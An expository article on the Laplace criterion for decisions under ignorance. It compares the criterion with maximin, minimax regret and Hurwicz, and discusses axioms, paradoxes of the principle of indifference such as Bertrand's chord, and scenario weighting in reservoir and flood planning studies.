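# The Laplace criterion: equal probabilities under ignorance as a decision rule

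## The rule, its three rivals and a worked example

The Laplace criterion is a rule for making decisions without any information about probabilities. A person lists the ways the world might be, gives each the same probability, and chooses the option with the highest average payoff. The rule belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and is named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827). Its three best-known rivals, maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule, date from the 1940s and early 1950s and use no probabilities. The four rules can lead to four different choices in the same problem. Unlike the other three, the Laplace criterion also depends on how many possibilities are listed.

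### States, options and payoffs

A decision problem has options, which are the things the agent can do, and states of nature, which are the mutually exclusive ways the world might be that affect how an option turns out. Each option has a payoff in each state. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives the example of an investor choosing among the stocks of several companies. The stocks are the options and three economic scenarios are the states, so the payoffs fill a table with a row for each stock and a column for each scenario. The investor's choice of scenarios is a partition, a way of dividing the possibilities into states. Another investor might use a finer partition by replacing "growth" with "growth with high inflation" and "growth with low inflation", which is called state splitting.

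The payoffs are utilities, not sums of money, and measure how good each outcome is for the agent. The Laplace criterion averages them, so the step from 1 to 2 has to matter as much as the step from 3 to 4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain such numbers from an agent's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, finds it "a bit odd" to rest a theory that rejects probabilities on such preferences. Of the four rules, only maximin can do without them, since it needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best.

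In their 1957 textbook, Luce and Raiffa sorted decisions into those under certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the agent has probabilities for the states, as a roulette player does, and can maximise expected utility by multiplying each payoff by the probability of its state, adding the results for each option, and choosing the option with the largest total. Under ignorance, the agent knows the states and the payoffs but has no probabilities. Many textbooks call this "uncertainty", a word that Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, thinks unfortunate because it seems to cover risk as well.

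The Laplace criterion turns a decision under ignorance into one under risk by supplying the missing probabilities. With n states, each gets 1/n, and the value of an option a is

V(a) = (1/n) × [u(a, s₁) + u(a, s₂) + … + u(a, sₙ)]

where u(a, s) is the utility of option a in state s. The factor 1/n is the same for every option, so in practice it is enough to add up each row of the table and choose the largest sum.

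### Where the rule comes from

The principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives that one has no reason to rank by likelihood, is much older than the decision rule. Longwood University's *The Principle of Indifference* traces it to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* of 1713, where Bernoulli reasoned that every ball in an urn is equally likely to come out because nothing favours one ball over another. Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, reduced the whole theory of chance to counting "equally possible" cases, meaning cases whose existence we are equally undecided about. Laplace did not name the idea. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries called it the principle of insufficient reason in 1886. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, thought this label "clumsy and unsatisfactory" and substituted "the Principle of Indifference", in a chapter that goes on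 to attack the principle at length. Both names are still in use.

The decision rules came later, within a few years of each other. Sinn (1980) dates the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule to 1945 and credits minimax regret to both Niehans in 1948 and Leonard Savage in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced his rule in February 1951 in a three-page note for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. That same year, the mathematician John Milnor studied the competing criteria axiomatically in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. The version published in 1954 lists the Laplace criterion beside its rivals.

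### One table, four rules

Suppose an agent has four options and recognises four states, with these utilities:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

No option is at least as good as another in every state, so the agent cannot rule any out at the start. Under the Laplace criterion, the agent chooses A, which averages 1.25, while the others each average 1.

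Under maximin, the agent chooses the option with the highest worst-case payoff. That is B, which guarantees 1, while A, C and D can each yield 0.

The Hurwicz rule ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs, with weight α on the best and 1 − α on the worst. A scores 2α, B scores 1, C scores 4α and D scores 3α. C comes first when α exceeds 1/4, and B comes first when α is below 1/4. B also wins under maximin, which is the Hurwicz rule with α set to zero. The agent has to supply α, and the table gives no basis for choosing it. In Denœux, α is instead the weight on the worst payoff, a "pessimism index", so the threshold would be 3/4.

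Minimax regret needs a second table. The regret of an option in a state is its shortfall from the best payoff available in that state. The best payoffs in the four columns are 2, 4, 1 and 1, and subtracting each option's payoffs from these gives:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
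| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, and that is D.

The same kind of disagreement can arise with less contrived numbers. In Denœux's investment example, once a stock that is never better than one of the others is removed, maximin's top choice is the stock that the Laplace criterion, minimax regret and an evenly weighted Hurwicz rule all rank last.

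### What each rule gives up

Milnor compared the rules by listing conditions that a good rule ought to meet and checking which rules meet them. The table sets out the main conditions, following the formal statements in Maskin and the plainer ones in TU Delft's lecture slides, *Games Against Nature* (2010).

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason for wanting it | Broken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options, without cycles | A cycle can leave the agent with no best option | None |
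| Symmetry | Relabelling options or states changes nothing | Under ignorance a label says nothing about likelihood | None |
| Strong domination | An option that is better in every state ranks higher | It is better whatever happens | None |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds as payoffs approach a limit also holds at the limit | Tiny differences in utility should not cause sudden reversals | None |
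| Linearity | Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, changes nothing | The unit and the zero of a utility scale are arbitrary | None |
| Column duplication | Adding a copy of an existing state changes nothing | Listing one possibility twice adds no information | Laplace |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option leaves the ranking of the old ones alone | Whether A beats D should depend only on A and D | Minimax regret |
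| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every payoff in one state changes nothing | A bonus the agent gets regardless of the choice is no reason for choosing one way | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Convexity | An even mixture of two equally good options is no worse than either | Hedging between equals should do no harm | Hurwicz, unless α is zero |

The four-option example shows the main failures. Splitting state 2 into two states with identical payoffs raises A's average to 1.4 and C's to 1.6. The Laplace choice moves from A to C although nothing about the options or the world has changed. In Denœux's version, the investor splits one economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, and then buys a different stock. The Laplace criterion therefore breaks the axiom that splitting a state in this way should not change the choice. This is awkward because Maskin holds that the axiom captures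 the idea of complete ignorance better than any other on the list. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule is sensitive to splitting.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent would never take can reverse the order of two others. If we add a fifth option E that pays 3 in state 4 and nothing otherwise, the best payoff in state 4 becomes 3. D's largest regret then rises from 1 to 3 while A's stays at 2, so the rule chooses A instead of D. E has a largest regret of 4 and comes last. Some agents may have reason to accept this reversal. TU Delft recommends the rule for elected officials who may have to justify a decision afterwards, and critics of an official do bring up the alternatives that were available.

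Suppose a fine lowers the payoff of each of the original four options by 2 in state 1. A's worst payoff is still 0, but B's falls to −1, so maximin switches from B to A. The Hurwicz rule with α at 1/3 switches from C to A. The Laplace criterion and minimax regret select the same options as before, because the fine lowers every average by the same amount and leaves every regret unchanged.

The case for Laplace depends heavily on column linearity. Milnor proved that any rule satisfying ordering, row adjunction, symmetry, strong domination and column linearity must be the Laplace criterion, and a two-state case shows why. Compare an option that pays (0, 4) with one that pays (2, 2), a certain 2. Column linearity allows the agent to subtract 2 from both payoffs in the second state, which leaves (0, 2) against (2, 0). These are equally good by symmetry, so the gamble is worth exactly its average.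 Similar steps reduce any option, over any number of states, to a certain payoff equal to its average, and strong domination then ranks the certain payoffs by size. The argument derives equal weights without assuming any probabilities. Gustafsson considers the worry that symmetry already assumes equal weights, and answers that maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule also satisfy symmetry but do not in general weight the states equally.

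Keeping column duplication instead leads to a rule in which only the best and worst payoffs count. Hurwicz found this result in 1951 and later refined it with Kenneth Arrow. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof, shown here with three states. The options (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0) each pay the same in state 2 as in state 3, so the agent may merge those two states. The comparison becomes (0, 10) against (10, 0), which is a tie by symmetry. Symmetry also makes (10, 0, 0) as good as (0, 0, 10). Therefore (0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 10) are equally good, and so is any option between them, such as (0, 7, 10).

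Denœux takes this theorem as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule, and the failures over duplicated states and added options as convincing grounds for rejecting Laplace and minimax regret. But the theorem can equally be used as an argument against column duplication. An agent who is indifferent between (0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 10) is willing to give up 10 in state 2 and get nothing in return. Gustafsson notes that maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule can all fail to prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better. The Laplace criterion always prefers it, since a higher payoff in any one state raises the average. The TU Delft slides use the same axioms but favour Laplace, because row adjunction matters a good deal in their field, column linearity less so, and column duplication "not at all". The axioms show exactly which properties each rule gives up, but a reader still has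 to decide which properties matter most, and that may well differ from one kind of problem to another.

### Whether pure ignorance exists

Some philosophers think agents are never in the situation these rules assume, where they can't assign probabilities to the states. In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Wolfgang Schwarz sees no reason why an agent couldn't assign at least vague probabilities. Schwarz thinks the rules for ignorance are useful mainly as a warning, because they are so bad that any minimally rational agent must have probabilities to work with.

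The main example is an argument against maximin. Two people walking in a park find a discarded plastic bag, and neither knows what is in it. One offers the other a million pounds, unless the bag holds a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case the other owes a penny. Maximin requires refusing, because the worst outcome of accepting is losing a penny. If pounds stand in for utility, accepting has the higher expected utility as soon as the chance of winning exceeds about one in a hundred million, and almost anyone knows enough about plastic bags to grant that. The example damages maximin but does much less against the other rules, since the agent would accept under the Laplace criterion, minimax regret or a Hurwicz rule with almost any weight on the best payoff. Schwarz admits that the argument does not show every such rule to be terrible.

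An older tradition holds that an ignorant agent can have no probabilities at all, rather than equal ones. Keynes denied that every probability has a numerical value, and cites the logician George Boole's view that entire ignorance of an event should be represented by the indefinite expression 0/0, not the fraction 1/2. The theory of belief functions, Denœux's subject, expresses the same distinction formally. Someone who has tested a die and found it fair believes in each face to degree 1/6, whereas someone who knows only that the die has six faces is certain that one of them will come up but has zero belief in each face taken singly.

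Schwarz also argues that, even if pure ignorance is possible, the Laplace criterion "is not really a rule for decision-making under ignorance", because it tells an agent without degrees of belief to adopt some and then act on them. This seems to describe the formula correctly, since 1/n is a probability like any other. A defender of the rule therefore has to explain why an agent with no reason to think one state more likely than another should believe in each to degree 1/n, when n is the number of states the agent listed.

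## Proofs and paradoxes: does ignorance justify equal probabilities?

*A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Sinn, 1980) gives probably the best argument for equal probabilities. Sinn argues from two axioms about preference that an agent who is completely ignorant about the states has to act as if each of the n states had a known probability of 1/n. The main objection is that the argument takes the list of states as given, although an agent can usually divide the same possibilities in several ways.

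### The urn and the coin

An urn contains black and white balls. A player names a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the ball has that colour. In one version of the game the player knows that half the balls are black, and in another the player knows nothing about the mix. Most people will pay more to play the first version. This is a form of the Ellsberg paradox, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

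Sinn, following Howard Raiffa, thinks these people are making a mistake. Suppose that a player facing the unknown urn lets a fair coin choose the colour. If a share p of the balls is black, the chance of winning is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p happens to be. With the coin, the unknown urn is exactly as good as the known one. But players typically have no preference between black and white in the unknown urn, and say they would pay the same with the coin as without it. If so, they should pay the same for all three games, which contradicts their first answer.

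The general proof uses the same method. For example, option C from the four-option table yields 4 in state 2 and nothing in the other three states.

1. Shift the payoffs along the row to make four versions of C: (0, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0), (0, 0, 0, 4) and (4, 0, 0, 0). An ignorant agent should find them equally good, since a preference for one would show that the agent thinks some state likelier than another.
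2. Offer a lottery whose prizes are versions of C. By the independence axiom, replacing one prize with an equally good prize leaves the lottery as good as before. Start with a lottery in which every prize is C itself and replace the prizes one at a time, until each of the four versions appears once. The result is still as good as C.
3. Give each version a probability of 1/4. Exactly one of the four pays 4 in any given state, so the lottery offers a 1/4 chance of 4 whichever state is the true one.

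C is therefore as good as a lottery with known odds. With n states, the same steps give each payoff a probability of 1/n.

Sinn's proof assumes less than Milnor's. It needs neither numerical utilities nor continuity, and the payoffs can be outcomes of any kind, as long as they include everything the agent cares about. An $800 insurance payment after a car crash is not interchangeable with an $800 prize in a year without one, unless the payoffs also count the loss from the crash. The proof justifies treating the states as equally probable, but not the full Laplace criterion. Choosing the option with the highest average utility also requires the remaining axioms of expected utility.

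An agent who follows maximin accepts the first step and rejects the second. Each version of C has a worst payoff of 0, but the lottery over them has an expected utility of 1 in every state. The agent would therefore rather draw a version at random than have any particular one, even though it regards them all as equally good. Sinn considers the independence axiom almost universally accepted, which would count against maximin. The first step is more open to dispute than the second.

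### Indifference and indecision

Sinn assumes that an agent with no reason to prefer one version to another is indifferent between them. De Cooman and Miranda (2008) argue in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry* that this kind of reasoning confuses indifference with indecision. They criticize Laplace's principle in general, but the distinction applies directly to Sinn's first step.

An agent knows that one coin is perfectly symmetrical but does not know whether a second coin is fair, heavily loaded or two-headed. With either coin, the agent can bet on heads or tails, winning a euro if right and losing a euro if wrong. The first coin's symmetry is a good reason to be indifferent between the two bets. With the second coin, the agent just has no reason to choose one bet over the other. An indifferent agent would switch bets for a cent, while an undecided agent might not. A single probability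 distribution cannot express this difference, because if it treats heads and tails alike, it has to give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins.

For complete ignorance, de Cooman and Miranda recommend using the set of all probability distributions over the states. The probability of heads can then be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent prefers one bet to another only if it is never worse and sometimes better. This makes sense of the choices in Ellsberg's game, since a bet on black might have no chance of winning, whereas the coin guarantees a chance of one half. It also avoids the problem of how to divide the states, because splitting a state never changes whether one option is at least as good as another in every state. The statistician Peter Walley proved that, for a finite list of possibilities, this is the only coherent model that treats them symmetrically and gives each event a lower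 probability that does not depend on what else is on the list.

The disadvantage is that the agent gets very little advice. None of the four options in the earlier table is at least as good as another in every state, so the agent remains undecided among all four and needs a further rule to choose.

Gustafsson also doubts that indecision is reasonable when two options differ only by a swap of payoffs between two states, because for any advantage of one option the other has an equal advantage. The advantages do seem equal in size, but they balance only if the two states count equally, which the undecided agent declines to assume. Equal probabilities therefore do not follow from ignorance alone, but they do follow if the agent also makes the natural assumption that symmetrical options are equally good.

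### Splitting a state

An agent who accepts Sinn's proof still needs a list of states to apply it to. In the four-option table, splitting state 2 changed the Laplace choice from A to C. The other three rules' choices stay the same, because a duplicate column leaves every option's best payoff, worst payoff and largest regret unchanged. If the agent instead splits state 3 into three states, the Laplace choice is B, with an average of 1 against 5/6 for A. By splitting states often enough, an agent can give the original states any positive fractions that add up to 1, so weighting states equally barely constrains their probabilities until the list is fixed.

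Keynes made the same point with countries. Someone who knows nothing about countries' areas or populations has no reason to think a man is more likely to come from one of France, Great Britain and Ireland than from another. If all three are equally likely, he is twice as likely to come from the British Isles (Great Britain and Ireland) as from France. But the same person has no reason to favour the British Isles over France either, so by the principle of indifference those two should be equally likely. Keynes thought it implausible that the number of names we know for parts of a region could be evidence about where people live.

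Sinn answers that the proof concerns subjective probabilities, so the list only has to reflect what the agent knows. The French mathematician d'Alembert counted three cases for two tosses of a coin: heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and tails twice. Counting these equally gives a 2/3 chance of at least one head, but the correct answer is 3/4. Sinn thinks d'Alembert should have given each case 1/3 if none seemed more likely than the others. A tree diagram with a fork for each toss would have shown that the cases have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

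Savage posed a harder problem, in which the agent knows two partitions and cannot tell which to use. An urn contains two balls, which may be both white, both black, or one of each. With these three states, the chance of drawing a mixed pair is 1/3. If the agent counts "white then black" and "black then white" separately, there are four states and the chance is 1/2. Sinn recommends giving the two partitions equal probability as well, which leads to

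½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½ = 5/12

But this figure depends on how many partitions the agent thought of, so Sinn's method replaces the problem of listing states with the problem of listing partitions. For example, adding a third partition that only distinguishes "mixed" from "not mixed" raises the answer to 4/9.

A continuous quantity has no obvious list of possibilities, so the usual approach is to give equal intervals equal probability. Keynes, borrowing an example from von Kries, considers a substance whose specific volume, the volume of a unit of mass, lies between 1 and 3. By the principle of indifference, the specific volume is as likely to be below 2 as above. The density is 1 divided by the specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and is as likely to be below 2/3 as above. But a density of 2/3 means a specific volume of 1.5, so the halfway point for specific volume is either 2 or 1.5, depending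 on which scale the agent uses.

### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known paradox of this kind in the late 1880s. Draw a chord at random in a circle. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, sets out Bertrand's three answers:

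- **1/3.** Fix one end of the chord and put a corner of the triangle there. The three corners cut the circumference into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side if its other end falls on the arc opposite.
- **1/2.** Fix the direction of the chord and consider where it crosses the radius perpendicular to it. The chord is longer than the side if it crosses the inner half of that radius.
- **1/4.** Consider the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than the side if the midpoint falls inside a concentric circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

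Each answer applies the principle of indifference, first to endpoints, then to distances from the centre and finally to areas.

Bertrand argued that "choose at random" is not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many cases. But Churchill and Williams (2026), in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, find the same conflict in finite lists of chords. If we space points evenly around the circle and list every chord that joins two of them, the share of long chords approaches 1/3 as the number of points grows. If we instead space midpoints evenly along evenly spaced radii, the share approaches 1/2. Both lists look fair, and each gives all its chords the same probability. Their construction for 1/4 mistakenly counts a chord as long only if its midpoint lies within a quarter of the radius from the centre. The correct distance is half the radius, which gives 1/2 again. Midpoints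 on a fine square grid would give 1/4.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the original question has a single answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he imagines someone tossing long straws onto a circle. The question does not specify the circle's size or position, or the direction from which an observer views it. Observers who differ only in these respects have the same information, so they should assign the same probabilities.

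Rotating the circle must make no difference, so only the midpoint's distance from the centre matters. Changing the circle's size must make no difference either, and from this Jaynes derives that the chance of a midpoint within distance r of the centre, in a circle of radius R, is (r/R)^q for some positive q. That rules out the method that gives 1/3. The chance of a long chord is (1/2)^q, so the answer 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and 1/4 to q = 2. A straw that crosses two overlapping circles of the same size forms a chord in each, and the midpoints of these chords generally lie at different distances from their circles' centres. The two circles can have the same distribution only if equal intervals of distance are equally likely, which requires q = 1 and gives the answer 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths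 from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the predicted distribution.

Shackel objects that Jaynes has solved a different problem from Bertrand's. The argument about overlapping circles works because a straw extends beyond the circle, so that a chord of one circle lines up with a chord of the other. Bertrand asks about a chord in one circle and does not connect it with chords anywhere else. The experiment confirms the answer for straws, but someone who dropped pebbles evenly over the circle and used them as the midpoints of chords would find 1/4. Alon Drory goes further, arguing in a passage quoted in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015) that all three classical answers follow from the same symmetries that Jaynes used.

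Another possible solution is to average over all the ways of choosing a chord. Shackel replies that the average itself needs weights and that no set of weights is the natural one, so the paradox returns at a higher level. Sinn's 5/12 ran into this difficulty. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) disputes the regress. Suppose that a number between 0 and 2 gives the position of a tossed stick, and cut that range into cells of equal length. Any weighting of the possible ways of tossing that treats equal cells alike gives each cell the same average probability, so every such weighting produces the uniform distribution.

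But this works only once we know which cells are equal. The same paper proves that no distribution stays the same under every stretching and squeezing of the range. If we squeeze the interval from 0 to 1 into half its length and stretch the rest to fill the gap, the probability of the interval from 0 to 1/2 rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes that indifference cannot determine how to measure size, and argues that the physical set-up has to. The probability is 1/2 for a tossed stick, 1/3 for two pebbles thrown onto the circumference, and 1/4 for one pebble thrown into the disc.

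This solution is reasonable for an agent who knows the physical process. However, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already objected to such solutions, arguing that we no longer need the principle of indifference if someone tells us which quantity to treat as uniform. Shackel has also moved towards a limited version of the principle. His 2024 book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, which has the same title as the earlier article, ends by proposing a more general principle that restricts the cases to which indifference applies.

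### The cost of ignoring splits

Gustafsson argues that sensitivity to splitting is no reason to prefer another rule to Laplace, because any rule that ignores splitting has to give up something at least as plausible. The argument does not try to solve these paradoxes. Its proof uses symmetry and row adjunction from Milnor's list. It also uses transitivity (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z) and dominance, which ranks an option above another if it is never worse and sometimes better.

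The proof needs three options, shown here after the agent has split state 2 into 2a and 2b:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, when only X and Y are available, X pays (2, 1) and Y pays (1, 2), so they are equally good by symmetry. If splitting makes no difference, they are still equally good with three states, and by row adjunction they remain so when Z is added. Swapping Y's payoffs in states 1 and 2b gives Z, so Y and Z are also equally good. By transitivity, X is as good as Z. But Z is never worse than X and pays more in state 2a, so by dominance Z is better.

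Each rule avoids the contradiction differently. The Laplace criterion ranks Y above X after the split. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate dominance, and minimax regret violates both dominance and row adjunction. Using dominance to break ties in maximin violates transitivity, because Z then beats X while Y ties with both. Leximin, a refinement of maximin that compares the second-worst payoffs when the worst are equal, satisfies dominance but is sensitive to splitting. It ranks X and Y equally before the split and ranks Y higher afterwards.

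De Cooman and Miranda's undecided agent can avoid the contradiction by refusing to rank X against Y or Y against Z. Gustafsson's theorem therefore applies only to agents who will rank symmetrical options, and for them it is a strong reply to the objection. A supporter of maximin can keep column duplication by giving up dominance, but giving up dominance seems harder to defend than letting choices depend somewhat on how we describe the states.

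As Gustafsson admits, none of this makes the choice of states less arbitrary. One suggestion is to treat two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. But almost any split would pass this test, since someone could offer a bet on whatever distinguishes the two new states, and there would be far too many states. If we count only the available options, there are fewer states, but adding an option can change them and so change the ranking of the other options, which violates row adjunction. Ignoring states and giving equal probability to each distinct outcome of an option doesn't help either. X and Z both have the outcomes 1 and 2, so they would rank as equally good even though Z is clearly better. Gustafsson offers no way of dividing states that is both workable and free of arbitrary choices.

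## Planning studies: equal weights on a list of scenarios

Engineers who plan reservoirs and flood defences still have to list the possible states. Each state is a scenario, a combination of rainfall, demand, land use and other inputs to a simulation. The field of decision making under deep uncertainty studies such problems. Uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possible inputs are, or how much the outcomes matter. Many researchers in the field reject equal weights, although some of their own methods for scoring plans rely on them.

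### Why planners distrust the average

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, who developed one of the field's main methods, think planners have "simply no way of knowing" how likely key long-term events are. Giving each of n scenarios a probability of 1/n still produces a precise number. A reader told that a water plan has an expected reliability of 90% cannot tell whether the probabilities came from a century of rainfall records or from the number of scenarios the analyst ran.

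Averaging can also favor a plan that fails disastrously in one scenario. Suppose one plan meets a city's demand for water every year in nine scenarios and never in the tenth. Its average reliability is 90%, so under the Laplace criterion it beats a plan that achieves 85% in all ten. A utility scale that reflected how bad it is for a city to run out of water could easily reverse the ranking, but planners often average physical quantities such as reliability or cost instead. Even with proper utilities, the disaster would get a weight of 1/10 only because the list has ten entries. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, think the field's main worry is that a plan can be the best under one guess at the probabilities and catastrophic under others that the evidence does not rule out.

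The analyst may also set the probabilities without noticing. If they run a dry climate model under eight emissions pathways and a wet model under two, equal weights on the ten runs make the dry model four times as probable as the wet one.

### Robust Decision Making

In Lempert and colleagues' method, Robust Decision Making, analysts first look for the conditions in which each plan would do badly, and only then ask how likely those conditions are. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology.

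1. Build a model and choose the plans. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users, and compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.
2. Generate many futures. They limited each uncertain quantity to a plausible range and used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of values. To keep the analysis manageable, they then varied only the five quantities that mattered most to the decision.
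3. Run every plan in every future and record its regret. A robust plan is one whose regret stays small across a wide range of futures.
4. Find out which conditions decide between the plans, and how probable they would have to be. The combined policy came out ahead when severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately probable. Analysts then search for futures that contradict the result, and revise the plans if they find any.

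Analysts use probabilities only at the end, as thresholds. Two ministers who disagree about the chance of severe damage can still support the same policy if both their estimates are above the threshold. However, the analysts must choose the ranges and the futures, and somebody has to decide what counts as a small regret. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on this in Lempert's work, and presume that the decision is left to the decision-makers.

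### How often the rules agree

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) measured how much the choice of rule matters in three planning problems. They describe each rule as three operations: transforming the simulated performance, selecting scenarios, and combining the results into one score.

| Rule | Performance used | Scenarios used | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | As simulated | All | Plain mean |
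| Maximin | As simulated | The worst | None needed |
| Hurwicz | As simulated | The best and the worst | Weighted mean |
| Minimax regret | Shortfall from the best plan | The one with the largest regret | None needed |
| Starr's domain criterion | Good enough or not | All | Share that pass |

The first problem is the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia. The planners had 72 options for adding desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes, and 125 scenarios that combined emissions pathways with climate models. They scored each option by the share of years in which supply met demand. The second is Lake Como in Italy, where an operator must keep the lake low enough to prevent floods and full enough to irrigate farms in summer. This case has 19 water-release policies and 28 climate scenarios. The third, the Waas, is a hypothetical river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta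 in the Netherlands. It has 11 flood-protection plans and 3,000 scenarios, which vary the climate, land use, the strength of the dikes and the damage a flood would do.

McPhail and colleagues checked whether two rules ranked each pair of plans in the same order. The percentages below are the shares of pairs on which the rules agreed.

| Rules compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: floods | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: casualties |
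|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and maximin | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Laplace and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Laplace and Hurwicz | 90% | 95% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |

The rules agree far more often here than the earlier four-option table might suggest, probably because one real plan tends to come fairly close to beating another in every scenario. No option in that table did.

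Maximin is the exception in Adelaide. It is meant for cautious planners, but it gives them little help here because many of the options never meet demand in their worst scenario and therefore tie at zero. A pair of options that ties under one rule but not the other does not count as agreement, so the 41% probably reflects many ties as well as real reversals.

Even rules that agree on 95% of pairs can lead to different decisions. The 72 Adelaide options form 2,556 pairs, so 5% is about 128 disagreements, and one of these could be over the top two options. Agreement falls sharply for rules that measure something other than typical or worst-case performance. Laplace and maximax, which ranks plans by their best case, agreed on only 53% of pairs for floods at Como. In Adelaide, Laplace agreed on just 9% of pairs with a measure of how sharply peaked the results are.

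These figures show how much the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is right, because each rule defines success differently. Someone who judges plans by their averages will always prefer the plan with the highest average.

The same limit applies to an earlier study of Lake Como by Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), from which McPhail and colleagues took their 19 policies. Giuliani and Castelletti simulated how the lake's operator would respond to climate change under different rules, including Laplace, maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz. The lake's performance varied considerably across the rules. Analysts who assume the wrong rule predict the operator's decisions badly and generally underestimate how well the lake will perform. The operator's attitude may also change after a run of good or bad years. These results are a good reason to find out which rule an operator follows, but they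 do not show which rule the operator should adopt.

### Changing the list of scenarios

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, changed the scenarios while keeping the rules fixed. They used the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical example in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Pollution brings economic benefits, but too much pushes the lake past an environmental threshold. Five quantities are uncertain, including how quickly the lake cleans itself.

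One study generated 300 lists of between 20 and 100 scenarios. Some lists covered the possible values evenly, some clustered around four very different futures, and some ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst. The study then scored 4,611 pollution plans on each list. A plan's score often changed by more than 10% from one kind of list to another, but under most rules, including Laplace, the ranking of the plans hardly changed.

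This is fairly good news for the Laplace criterion, since a planner choosing a plan needs only the ranking. Deliberate state splitting can change the Laplace choice, but ordinary differences in how analysts sample scenarios had little effect here. However, all the lists used the same ranges for the same five quantities, so the study did not test what happens when analysts disagree about the ranges. McPhail and colleagues mention an airport-planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptable one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when they covered a wide range.

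McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, recommend repeating the analysis with several rules and several lists of scenarios when planners are unsure which to use. The choice is easy if the ranking of plans stays the same. Otherwise, planners have to use their judgement, and may have to conclude that no plan is clearly the most robust.

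### Counting scenarios

Planners who dislike averages often count the scenarios in which a plan is good enough. This is the version of Starr's domain criterion in the table above, and it gives every scenario the same weight. It is equivalent to the Laplace criterion with a utility of 1 if the plan is good enough and 0 if it isn't. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta pointed out the same equivalence for their own measure of robustness in 1972. McPhail and colleagues wrote in 2021 that measures of robustness generally involve "implicit probabilistic assumptions".

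Martin Starr's original criterion, from the 1960s, gives equal weight to probability distributions instead of scenarios. The agent considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to the states, and chooses the option that has the highest expected utility under the largest share of them. Starr thought this better than the Laplace criterion, which depends on a single assignment. But the results can be odd. Suppose there are two states and three plans:

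| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | Share of distributions where it is best | Share where it averages at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 | 40% | 50% |
| Q | 10 | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| R | 6 | 6 | 20% | 100% |

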